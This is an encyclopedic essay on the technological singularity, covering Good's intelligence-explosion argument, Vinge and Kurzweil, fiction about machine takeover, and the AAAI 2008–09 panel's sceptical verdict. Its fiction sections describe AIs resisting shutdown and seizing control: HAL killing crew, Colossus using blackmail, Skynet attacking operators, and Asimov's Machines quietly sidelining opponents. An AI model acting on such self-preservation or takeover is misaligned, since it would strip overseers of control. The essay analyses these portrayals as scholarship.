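# Public and expert opinion on the technological singularity, and the influence of sceptical research organisations

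## What people are asked to believe about the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which humans can no longer predict or control technological change, usually because of machine intelligence. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers discussed it for decades before anyone ran a survey on it, and they used the word for several different events. A person can reject one of these and accept another, which makes opinion about "the singularity" hard to interpret. A respondent who answers no may be denying that machines will ever redesign themselves, or only that it will happen by 2045.

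### How the idea took shape

Accounts of the singularity usually start with one sentence in a memoir of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician and computing pioneer who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. Ulam wrote that these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in any form we know. He did not date the conversation, and the wording is his paraphrase. He did not mention intelligent machines there. The sentence directly follows von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose its present curiosity about science, so the two men may have been discussing the fate of civilisation in general.

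The British statistician I. J. Good introduced machines into the idea. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then undergo an "explosive" development, by which Good meant one far faster than any before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He admitted that he might be wrong and that machines might remain useful for storing and finding information but for little that needs real intelligence, though he thought this unlikely.

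Good published the version that later writers quote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The argument runs as follows:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
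4. Those machines could design better ones again. There would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The argument applies only if somebody builds the first such machine. Good also predicted that this would more likely than not happen within the twentieth century, but one can accept the argument without that prediction. People who repeat the passage often leave out the proviso that the machine must be docile. Yet Good also opened the paper by declaring that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so the paper contained both the hope and the warning.

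The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), rebuilt the argument on three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, soon after that there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and soon after that there will be AI far beyond any human. Chalmers used "soon after" loosely, to mean within decades, and qualified every premise with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, deliberate prevention or disinclination. He also assumed, for simplicity, that intelligence can be measured and compared across systems. An opponent can resist the conclusion by denying any of these.

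Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, established "the Singularity" as a term. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling" at the idea. He made the case at length ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored. He expected that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He thought this could happen in four ways: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts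 had been making such promises for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and he remarked that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking only of normal progress. He argued that once superhuman minds drive progress, they will build still better minds on a still shorter time scale, and the rest of us will have to discard our models of the future. He acknowledged that he might be wrong, because single neurons might compute far more than most people believed, which could leave the hardware of 1992 as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain's computing power. In that case, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, and people would live in a golden age that was also an end of progress.

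The dates that most readers know come from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose popular book *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) repeats its theory and describes several converging trends, in which computing gets cheaper, biologists understand the body better, and engineers work at ever smaller scales. Kurzweil attributes these trends to a "law of accelerating returns", by which each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design. He expects them to end with people connecting their brains to computers and merging with AI. Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a function has no defined value, as when one divides by zero, but Kurzweil insists that he means it as a metaphor. He expects a change too radical for present minds to grasp, though not an infinitely fast one, and he thinks people will improve their own minds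 quickly enough to adapt.

Kurzweil expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029, when he says a computer will pass the Turing test by conversing as a human would. He puts the singularity at around 2045. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reconstructs how he got the later date. On his figures, 1,000 dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s. The world will be spending about 10¹² dollars a year on computing, a billion times as much, so each year's new machines will add about 10²⁶ computations per second. That is also his estimate for all living human brains together. He nevertheless places the singularity in the mid-2040s, when 1,000 dollars will buy 10²⁶ computations per second and a year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, which he considers disruptive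 enough. AI Impacts found it unclear why the singularity should require a billion times the capacity of human brains.

### Three claims under one word

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted talk of the singularity into three schools. The accelerating change school, which includes Kurzweil, holds that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The "event horizon" school, represented by Vinge, holds that when minds better than ours exist, the future will differ in kind from anything we have known. The intelligence explosion school, represented by Good, holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Ulam's sentence contains early versions of the first two ideas but doesn't mention a self-improving machine.

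The three ideas support one another in their mild forms, but Yudkowsky pointed out that their strong forms contradict one another. If technology follows smooth curves, as Kurzweil claims, a forecaster can say decades ahead when a given machine will arrive. If Vinge is right that nobody can predict what a mind cleverer than their own will do, forecasting becomes impossible once such a mind exists. If machines take over the work of design, as in Good's loop, progress will depart from the old curve. Someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 therefore contradicts both Vinge and Good. It also follows that a person's distrust of Kurzweil's curves doesn't show what they think of Good's loop.

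An intelligence explosion is the rapid chain of ever more capable machines that Good described, and Chalmers uses "singularity" to mean only this. The process behind it is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps to build a better one. This does not require any single machine to rewrite itself. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, researchers at Forethought distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production respectively. They expect the software loop to run fastest because it only has to wait for a new model to be trained, while the production loop has to wait for new factories.

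Superintelligence means a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Chalmers defines it as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, usually human-level ability across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary widely. Survey researchers often ask instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Either AGI or HLMI could in principle arrive without an intelligence explosion following.

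Two further terms describe what might go wrong. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they run. AI takeover is more serious and means that machines gain lasting control over human society against people's wishes. This idea is older than Good's argument. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this line in a timeline of early ideas about the danger.

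### Whether, when, how fast, and how good

Researchers and pollsters collect opinions on whether a singularity will happen, when it would happen, how fast it would unfold, and whether the result would be good. People often answer only one of these questions, leaving others to infer their views on the rest.

Someone can believe that AGI will happen without believing that the singularity will. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but denies that their intelligence would then grow at anything like the rate the hypothesis needs.

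Good's two dates for an ultraintelligent machine, 1978 and the end of the twentieth century, both passed without one. Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021, and later disowned the estimate. Vinge's predicted window runs until 2030, and several company leaders said in 2026 that the singularity had already begun. People who expect a distant date may still think the event is likely. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but in the same paragraph he gave it better than even odds before 2100.

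The claims differ most on speed. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold if it grew by 2 percent a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. Chalmers shows how such figures arise. If human-level AI designs processors, and doubling their speed takes two years of work, the AI then works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total, because the series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics would stop the process short of infinity.

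Good treated whether the outcome would be beneficial as a separate question. In a 1959 report, which Stafforini excerpts in an online collection of quotations, he wrote that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

Ruth, an invented respondent, is a retired nurse who puts the chance of a singularity this century at 10 percent. She thinks that if it came, it would come after 2080 and be over in a few weeks, and she is 90 percent sure that it would leave people worse off. Pollsters would count her as a sceptic if they asked whether she expects a singularity, and as worried if they asked whether the prospect frightens her, though both answers would be honest. Her overall chance of a bad singularity is 0.10 × 0.90, or 9 percent. A devoted reader of Kurzweil who thought a singularity 90 percent likely, and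 10 percent likely to turn out badly if it came, would arrive at the same figure.

A "negative" view of the singularity can therefore mean doubt, the opinion that it will not happen, or fear, the opinion that it would do harm if it did. Ruth holds both views, and Thorstad argues for doubt. In 1993 Vinge had some doubt and a great deal of fear. He thought that competition would defeat any law against building such machines, that nobody could confine them for long, and that the physical extinction of the human race was one possibility and perhaps not the most frightening. A single negative total that combines doubt and fear groups people who may disagree about whether the singularity will happen. Yudkowsky also complained that people mock the whole subject as "geek religion", which is an opinion about the believers and hardly addresses the claim.

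Most of the opinions on record come from learned societies, frontier laboratories and the general public. Learned societies are membership bodies of researchers, such as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Frontier laboratories are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they have a commercial stake in how people see their products. The general public has mostly encountered the idea of the singularity through news reports and fiction.

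## Stories of machines overthrowing human society

Writers imagined machines replacing humanity a century before Good described an intelligence explosion. In most of the famous stories the machines rebel, and in a few they become dominant without fighting. Far fewer stories include machines that design better machines, the step on which Good's argument depends.

### From Butler to Asimov

On 13 June 1863, *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler under the pseudonym "Cellarius". Butler was a young Englishman who farmed sheep there and later became a novelist. He described machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than animals or plants, and argued that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals. He observed that people kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves,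 and expected this power to become for machines what intellect has been for humans. He also observed that every day more people were spending their lives tending machines. He concluded that machines would eventually hold the real power over the world, and that the only question was when.

Butler described the machines as free of jealousy, greed and ambition. He expected them to treat us about as well as we treat horses and dogs, because they would still need people to feed, repair and build them. Machines were already helping to make other machines in 1863, but he thought it would be a long time before they could reproduce by themselves. The only war in the letter is one that Butler wanted humans to start, to destroy every machine. He added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. Other Victorians had similar ideas. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century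 ideas about mechanisation and evolution, counts at least three authors in the twenty years after 1860 who wrote at length about machines that reproduce and evolve.

Butler reworked the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about an imaginary country whose people destroyed most of their machines in a revolution long ago. Three chapters are the narrator's translation of a book that gives their reasons. Here the humans win because they act while the machines are still weak. Some reviewers thought Butler was trying to make Darwin's theory look absurd, which he denied in the preface to the second edition.

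The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his play *R.U.R.* (1920). As Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues note in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022), Čapek's robots are biological rather than mechanical workers. A factory sells them around the world as cheap labour, governments arm them as soldiers, and people stop having children. A scientist at the factory then makes some robots more like humans. These robots come to resent their masters and lead a revolt that kills everyone except one man. They win because they are numerous and armed and already do all the work. They cannot improve themselves, and they cannot make more robots because one of the human characters has burned the only instructions.

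The American writer John W. Campbell, who later edited the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*, took almost the opposite approach in "The Last Evolution" (1932). People and machines live together peacefully until invaders from another star attack the solar system and wipe out the human race. A machine then creates a superior successor made of pure force, which drives the invaders away, and the machines inherit the solar system without having rebelled.

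Isaac Asimov grew tired of the revolt plot. He called the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex", after the creature that turns on its maker in Mary Shelley's novel of 1818. He replied with robots that engineers had built to be safe. In stories that he began publishing in the early 1940s and collected in *I, Robot* (1950), every robot obeys three laws:

1. A robot may not injure a human, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
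2. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law.
3. It must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the first or second law.

People have since taken these laws more seriously than the stories justify. Osawa and colleagues point out that most of the plots in *I, Robot* depend on behaviour that nobody could have predicted from the laws alone. They also mention a robot charter at Chiba University in Japan and a Korean charter on robot ethics that draw on the laws. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the literary scholar Kanta Dihal calls the laws a storytelling device and finds it "slightly terrifying" that a 100-page US Navy report referred to them.

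Asimov also wrote one of the few early stories that resemble Good's argument. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four Machines run the world economy. Mathematicians designed an electronic brain and used it to design a more complicated one. After ten such steps, they no longer understood the result. The Machines apply the first law to humanity as a whole. Losing the Machines would harm everyone, so they deliberately make small errors that reduce their human opponents' influence. By the end, they control human society without most people noticing.

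### Computers in command

Later writers often gave the machine control of a country's weapons. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the American government hands its nuclear missiles to a computer and seals it off so that nobody can interfere. Colossus discovers a similar Soviet machine, and the two link up and are soon exchanging mathematics that no human understands. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until it is restored. Colossus then announces that it will govern the world and orders people to build it a larger home. Its intelligence grows very quickly, but it wins by blackmail, and only because its makers made sure that nobody could switch it off.

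HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), reports a fault that the astronauts cannot find. When it learns that they are thinking of disconnecting it, it kills all but one of them, and the survivor shuts it down. Arthur C. Clarke's accompanying novel explains that HAL had orders to hide the purpose of the mission, which conflicted with its basic design to report accurately. HAL never tries to redesign itself or to rule anybody outside the ship.

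In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future explains that the military trusted a computer network, Skynet, to run its defences. Skynet "got smart", decided that all humans were a threat and started a nuclear war. By 2029 the human resistance is winning, so Skynet sends a killer back in time to prevent the birth of the resistance's leader. The sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), adds that Skynet learned at a geometric rate and attacked when its frightened operators tried to shut it down. This is close to an intelligence explosion, but it takes up only a few lines of dialogue in a series that consists mostly of armed robots hunting people.

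In *The Matrix* (1999), machines have already won a war against humans. A character says that humans created a single AI, which produced a race of machines, and that nobody remembers which side attacked first. Humans blocked out the sun to deprive the machines of solar power. The machines responded by farming people for body heat and electricity, and they keep their captives docile inside a simulation of the year 1999, which most of them believe is real.

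### What the plots leave out of Good's argument

In the typical plot, machines fight because they resent their treatment, want to rule or feel threatened. Good's argument depends only on a machine being better than people at designing machines, not on any such motive. Such a machine could fail to meet his condition that it be docile even if it felt no hatred towards people.

Machines design or create more capable machines in "The Last Evolution", and in "The Evitable Conflict" they do so together with human mathematicians. Colossus and Skynet become more capable after people switch them on, and the first AI in *The Matrix* creates others, but the films spend little time on this before the conflict. *R.U.R.* and *2001* depict rebellion without this kind of improvement. People improve Butler's machines for centuries, and the machines do not rebel.

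The films therefore leave out how each improvement makes the next one easier, and how unequal the two sides would become. A decades-long war requires opponents of roughly similar ability, yet Skynet can send a robot through time and still loses to people hiding in ruins. A superintelligence in Chalmers's sense would hardly need a long guerrilla war to take over. Good's hope that the machine would do what people want is also largely absent from the films.

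Dramatists have practical reasons for these choices. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), written with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, notes that film and television need bodies to show on screen and that storytellers favour human dramas. A resentful robot played by an actor is easier to film than a computer improving a chip design, even if much depends on the design.

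The stories are better on loss of control. The governments in *Colossus* and the *Terminator* films hand their most important decisions to machines before anything has gone wrong, and find out too late that they cannot take them back. Butler described the same thing happening slowly, as people came to depend on machines. Colossus, HAL and Skynet all resist being disconnected, and none needs to be cruel to do so, because a machine cannot carry out its task once it is switched off. Clarke's explanation of HAL and Asimov's puzzles about the three laws also show how a machine can do harm by following instructions its makers thought were safe.

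These strengths and gaps affect how one should interpret people's opinions. Someone who laughs at *The Terminator* has a reason to doubt that robot armies will attack cities, and someone frightened by the film may fear an AI takeover, but both may have no opinion on whether machines could design better machines and cause an intelligence explosion.

### Writers who advised and researchers who read

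Good, who had described the intelligence explosion in 1965, advised Kubrick on computers for *2001*. Clarke also put him into the novel, where Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky show in the 1980s how artificial neural networks can grow by themselves under any learning program. HAL is a product of their method. In both the novel and the film, HAL malfunctions and kills people on its ship.

Vinge, who had published science fiction since the 1960s, wrote about the singularity in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) before his NASA-sponsored essay of 1993. The novel's characters have skipped forward through time and find the Earth empty. They argue about whether the rest of humanity died or passed through a singularity, and Vinge never shows the event itself. He later recalled trying to write a story about the first person with artificially amplified intelligence. Campbell, by then a magazine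 editor, rejected it and told him that nobody could write such a story. In the 1993 essay, Vinge used this difficulty as evidence, writing that science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology honestly were among the first to feel that they could not see past a certain point in the future.

Vinge's experience helps to explain why the singularity is rare in popular plots. Novelists can describe a strong or spiteful machine, but they cannot easily write the thoughts of a mind much cleverer than their own.

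Researchers have also borrowed from fiction. Osawa and colleagues note that iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, took its name from Asimov's book, and they list "robotics" and the singularity as technical terms that came from science fiction. They also cite the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who blames Kurzweil's use of the singularity for exaggerated claims about technology. The anthropologist Beth Singler told the University of Cambridge she was concerned that young white men write most AI stories for other young white men, and that these stories directly affect researchers and their work.

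*Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* (2019) analyses 121 mentions of fictional robots in research papers and finds that most are neutral or utopian. Philosophical papers mention such robots more often than technical papers do. A mention is weak evidence of influence, since an author may add one to an introduction after finishing the work. But the findings suggest that computer scientists often treat fictional robots as examples of what they would like to build, or simply as familiar names, rather than as threats.

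### Counting hopes and fears

Famous stories of machine revolt are a poor sample of fiction because people remember the frightening examples. Several groups of scholars have tried to study fiction more systematically, but they examined what writers and film-makers produced and did not test whether audiences believed it. The AAAI's panel of 2008–2009 thought that novels and films added to public concern, but only experiments on readers and viewers can show whether they do.

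Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works. They sorted the main themes into four pairs, each consisting of a hope and the fear that goes with it:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI helps people to live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose their identity and become more like machines |
| Ease: AI frees people from work | Obsolescence: AI leaves people without a job or a purpose |
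| Gratification: AI satisfies people's desires | Alienation: people prefer machines to one another |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: the machines turn against their owners |

Cave and Dihal pair each hope about intelligent machines with a fear. They say that which one people end up with depends on control. A country that builds intelligent weapons expects to dominate its enemies, but this hope becomes a fear of revolt when it can no longer command the weapons. Cave and Dihal's eight themes include machine revolt but not the intelligence explosion. Their table has equal numbers of hopes and fears because of the pairing, so it doesn't show how often writers used each one.

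The Royal Society describes an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles in which control, or the loss of it, came up repeatedly in films about AI. The Society's report found that popular portrayals in the English-speaking West tend to be either exaggeratedly optimistic or melodramatically pessimistic.

Osawa and colleagues measured the characters themselves. Seven specialists from an association of Japanese science fiction writers, six critics and one author, helped them to choose 115 AI systems from works that appeared between 1912 and 2019. Of these works, 93 came out first as novels, 12 as comics, seven as films and three as plays. Two experts scored each system on features such as friendliness to humans, consciousness and ability to learn, using five steps from 0 to 1, and they agreed closely. The researchers then used a statistical method that groups similar cases, and found four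 types:

| Type of AI | Number | Average friendliness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 46 | 0.84 | Atom in *Astro Boy* |
| Buddy, such as a vehicle that works with people | 26 | 0.56 | HAL 9000 |
| Infrastructure, usually on a network | 25 | 0.82 | Skynet |
| Machine with little intelligence | 18 | 0.58 | Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |

The average friendliness across all four groups, weighted by the number of systems in each, is about 0.73. The differences between the four types were not statistically significant, but the overall average is hard to reconcile with the idea that fictional AI is usually hostile. Even the group that contains Skynet scores 0.82. That group is also the most recent, with an average date of 1994, and it resembles present AI systems more than a metal humanoid does.

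The sampling method makes the result less reassuring. The researchers wanted variety, so where several systems had similar characteristics, they kept only the original. If fifty films copied the same robot revolt, the study would count it once. The study is good evidence that writers have imagined many friendly machines, but poor evidence about what a typical viewer sees. It also included only seven films, although films made Skynet and HAL famous.

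Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, studied only films. They searched the Internet Movie Database for films about robots and artificial intelligence, found 113, and collected 565 pages of plot synopses. They then used software that sorts passages by the words that occur together, which classified 73 percent of the text into six groups. The largest, which they named "antagonist", made up 27.07 percent of the classified text and came mainly from the *Terminator* films, along with *RoboCop* and the animated film *9*. The next largest, "support", made up 22.11 percent and came mostly from *Star Wars*, where robots fight on the side of the human heroes. A group about systems that dictate how people behave (11.78 percent) came mostly from the *Matrix* films, and one about governments and institutions (8.28 percent) included *Colossus* and *2001*.

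These percentages are shares of text and cannot be converted into shares of films, because a long series with detailed synopses counts for more than a single film with a short one. The software also could not identify why characters were fighting. Typical words in the antagonist group include "door", "truck", "shoot" and "pistol", which would suit almost any action film. The group makes up about a fifth of all the text, including the part that the software could not classify. Hostile machines are evidently common in films, but Peiro and colleagues did not find that they dominate them.

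None of the three classifications records whether a machine designs a better machine. Osawa and colleagues scored the ability to learn, but HAL could learn and never built a successor. Scholars have counted friendly machines, hostile machines and several kinds of hope, so their studies cannot show how often fiction depicts an intelligence explosion. The impression that such depictions are rare comes from reading individual works.

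Much fiction about intelligent machines is openly hopeful. A Royal Society review traces the idea of such machines back to Homer's *Iliad*, in which golden attendants faithfully serve the god who made them. In modern fiction it singles out Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent AIs called Minds govern a whole society. The Minds are more capable than people, so a reader could come away believing in superintelligence without fearing it. *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the Royal Society's news release about the review, contrasts the aggressive machines of Western stories with those of Japanese stories, which more often appear as friends or tools. Its example is Doraemon, a robot cat.

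The samples are too narrow to test that contrast well. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) describes the eight hopes and fears as a framework for English-language Western narratives. The Royal Society's report concentrates on the United Kingdom. *AI Narratives*, a collection of sixteen scholarly chapters, is also limited to the English-speaking West, according to a review in Reviews in History. Osawa and colleagues drew 55 of their 115 examples from Japan and 52 from the United States, and acknowledge that this may have affected their results.

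An emphasis on American films matters less for studying European audiences, who mostly watch them. Peiro and colleagues cite an industry report in which American films hold 69 percent of the European market. According to the same report, China and India sold the most cinema tickets in the world in 2019, more than 1.5 billion each, and their own films circulate mostly at home. The content studies are therefore little guide to the fictional machines that audiences in the two most populous countries grew up with.

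## How the AAAI panel of 2008–2009 reached its sceptical verdict

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the AAAI, convened a panel of computer scientists to discuss the long-term future of their field. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a singularity and a large-scale loss of control. They called the text, which is only a few pages long, an interim report.

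### Why Horvitz convened the panel, and who sat on it

In *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (The New York Times, 2009), Horvitz said that technologists had begun to replace religion in the previous five to eight years, and that their ideas resembled the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will take the faithful up to heaven. He had sensed that AI researchers would eventually have to make "some sort of statement or assessment", because technology enthusiasts were becoming louder and other people were very worried about intelligent machines.

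The panel was therefore partly a response to outsiders, but its official task was broad. On its page about the study, the AAAI asked panel members to consider what AI might achieve and when, including machines that match or surpass human intelligence. It also asked them to address concerns about losing control of such machines, and to discuss whether researchers needed guidelines or autonomous systems needed built-in limits. The AAAI cited Good on the intelligence explosion and Vinge on the singularity, as well as popular films and Asimov's laws. It promised that the panel's report would cover "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties.

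The panel had 25 members, including the two chairs. The best known included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Sebastian Thrun and the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Kurzweil and Vinge were not members. Horvitz and Selman described the members as leading AI researchers but did not explain how they were chosen.

The panel's 25 respected members were not a random sample of the profession, so their views cannot show what AI researchers in general thought. A different choice of experts might have produced a different verdict. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, lists prominent researchers who took a singularity or the dangers of superintelligence seriously. They include Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, the roboticist Hans Moravec, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (training by reward).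 Of the ten living researchers on the list, only David McAllester sat on the AAAI panel. Some of the others may have reached or published their views after 2009, so the list does not prove that Horvitz passed over known dissenters.

### Three subgroups and a weekend at Asilomar

The panel divided into three subgroups. McAllester, a professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the subgroup on the pace of AI, public concerns and human control, which therefore covered the singularity. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California chaired one that the AAAI lists as "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing". David Waltz of Columbia University led the discussion of ethical and legal questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake.

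Members worked by email and telephone for several months before they met in private at the Asilomar conference grounds on the California coast. The AAAI dates the meeting to 21–22 February 2009 and lists 19 attendees, so six members were absent. The New York Times gives the date as 25 February.

Horvitz and Selman, the AAAI panel's chairs, wrote that they chose Asilomar mainly because it is a "fabulous place" to reflect, but also for its symbolism. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They had already halted certain experiments for fear of biohazards, and the conference led to guidelines that allowed the research to continue. Horvitz and Selman wanted to show the same sense of responsibility, and to write something as crisp and readable as the biologists' report.

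According to the chairs, the resemblance ended there. The biologists had to respond urgently to a rapid series of discoveries, and they met soon after a moratorium on the research. AI, by contrast, had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. The chairs still thought AI deserved attention because companies were putting it to use faster, people were relying more on automation, and toolkits were making advanced methods available to developers outside research. Some panelists also noticed a sense of urgency among non-experts, for which the chairs cited Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same title.

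Selman added another contrast in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later. The DNA experiments posed an immediate risk to the researchers and the population, and physical containment did much to reduce it. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but would find it much harder to restrict the technologies behind them, such as face recognition, which already existed. This makes AI harder to govern than recombinant DNA, whereas the contrast in the interim report mostly makes AI seem less urgent.

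Six panel members presented highlights of the discussions in a one-hour session at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) on 15 July 2009. The IJCAI programme entry, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*, still described one subgroup as working on the nature and timing of disruptive advances. The chairs' interim report, published in August, called the second subgroup "Shorter-Term Challenges" and discussed only problems already in view. It gave no estimate of when AI might reach any level of ability, although the AAAI had asked the panel to consider timing.

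### The wording of the verdict

McAllester's subgroup reviewed earlier writing about an intelligence explosion, along with research on rules for autonomous systems, which the chairs compared to Asimov's laws. Horvitz and Selman reported the following conclusions:

- There was "overall skepticism" about the prospect of an intelligence explosion, about a "coming singularity" and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems".
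- Members nevertheless agreed that it would be valuable to study how to understand and verify the range of behaviours of complex computer systems, in order to minimise unexpected outcomes.
- Some panelists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds of accelerating intelligence.
- The group suggested telling people and organisations outside the field that the radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and drawing attention to the benefits of AI and to shorter-term problems.

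The panel's negative view of the singularity was one of doubt. Its members did not share the public's fear, and the chairs described them as deeply enthusiastic and optimistic about what AI would do for the world.

It is less clear what the panel members doubted. The chairs described an intelligence explosion as computers one day beginning to design computers more intelligent than themselves. Good's argument also requires those new computers to design still more intelligent ones. A member who thought machines would never design better machines and one who expected them to do so slowly could both have called themselves sceptics, though forecasters would draw very different conclusions from the two opinions.

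The request for a better definition is also hard to reconcile with the advice to reassure the public. Horvitz and Selman expected technical work to improve people's understanding of how likely an intelligence explosion was and what risks its different forms would carry. If so, the existing understanding was incomplete, yet the subgroup was ready to tell outsiders that the likelihood was low. The two positions are compatible if members found every version implausible, but the chairs did not report this.

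### Utopia and catastrophe under one label

Horvitz and Selman used the word "radical" for both the utopian view, which they associated with Kurzweil and his technological singularity, and the fear of robots escaping control, which they thought popular novels and films had fuelled. They said both frighten people because both predict drastic change, often through people losing control of the machines they create. They cited no opinion poll or other evidence of what the public believed or feared.

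The explanation suits the films better than it suits Kurzweil, whose singularity does not depend on people losing control. The films' plots, however, rarely require an intelligence explosion. Dividing people into utopians and frightened film-goers also leaves out anyone who rejects Kurzweil's forecast as far too optimistic but still thinks that people might lose control of a powerful machine.

The AAAI had named Good and Vinge when it set the panel's task. The chairs named neither in the interim report, although they mentioned that members had reviewed earlier writing on the subject. Good had allowed for both utopia and extermination, and Vinge had given arguments for his fears, so neither man fit the report's pairing of a utopian author with frightening stories. Anyone who knew the debate only from the report would find no argument that a very capable machine might be dangerous.

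The 2012 book *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted Horvitz and Selman's report with Vinge's comments as an appendix. He agreed that AI research was only one part of a much larger human effort, and that better collaboration between people and computers was important. He added that talk of the singularity is only partly about avoiding disaster, and that most people who joined the effort would do so for happy reasons. Vinge evidently felt both hope and fear, which is another reason not to sort people into utopians and pessimists.

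The label also suggested that these ideas belonged to outsiders. Horvitz and Selman wrote that the general public, science-fiction writers and futurists tended to dwell on radical outcomes. Selman later recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that panelists had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". But the chair of the subgroup on control held one of these radical views himself.

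### What the chairs left out

According to a newspaper article quoted in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, McAllester believed that machines would inevitably be able to design and build better versions of themselves, which he called an "incredibly dangerous scenario". In a conversation reproduced in the same post, he would not commit to a date for the singularity but said that it could come within the next couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. He wrote on his blog that nobody can really predict when human-level AI will arrive, and that this uncertainty made it prudent to think about keeping such systems friendly.

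The word "overall" allows for a dissenter like McAllester, but the chairs did not mention his opinion or say how many members shared it. The other two subgroup chairs spoke at the July briefing, but McAllester was not on the programme. He may simply have been unable to attend.

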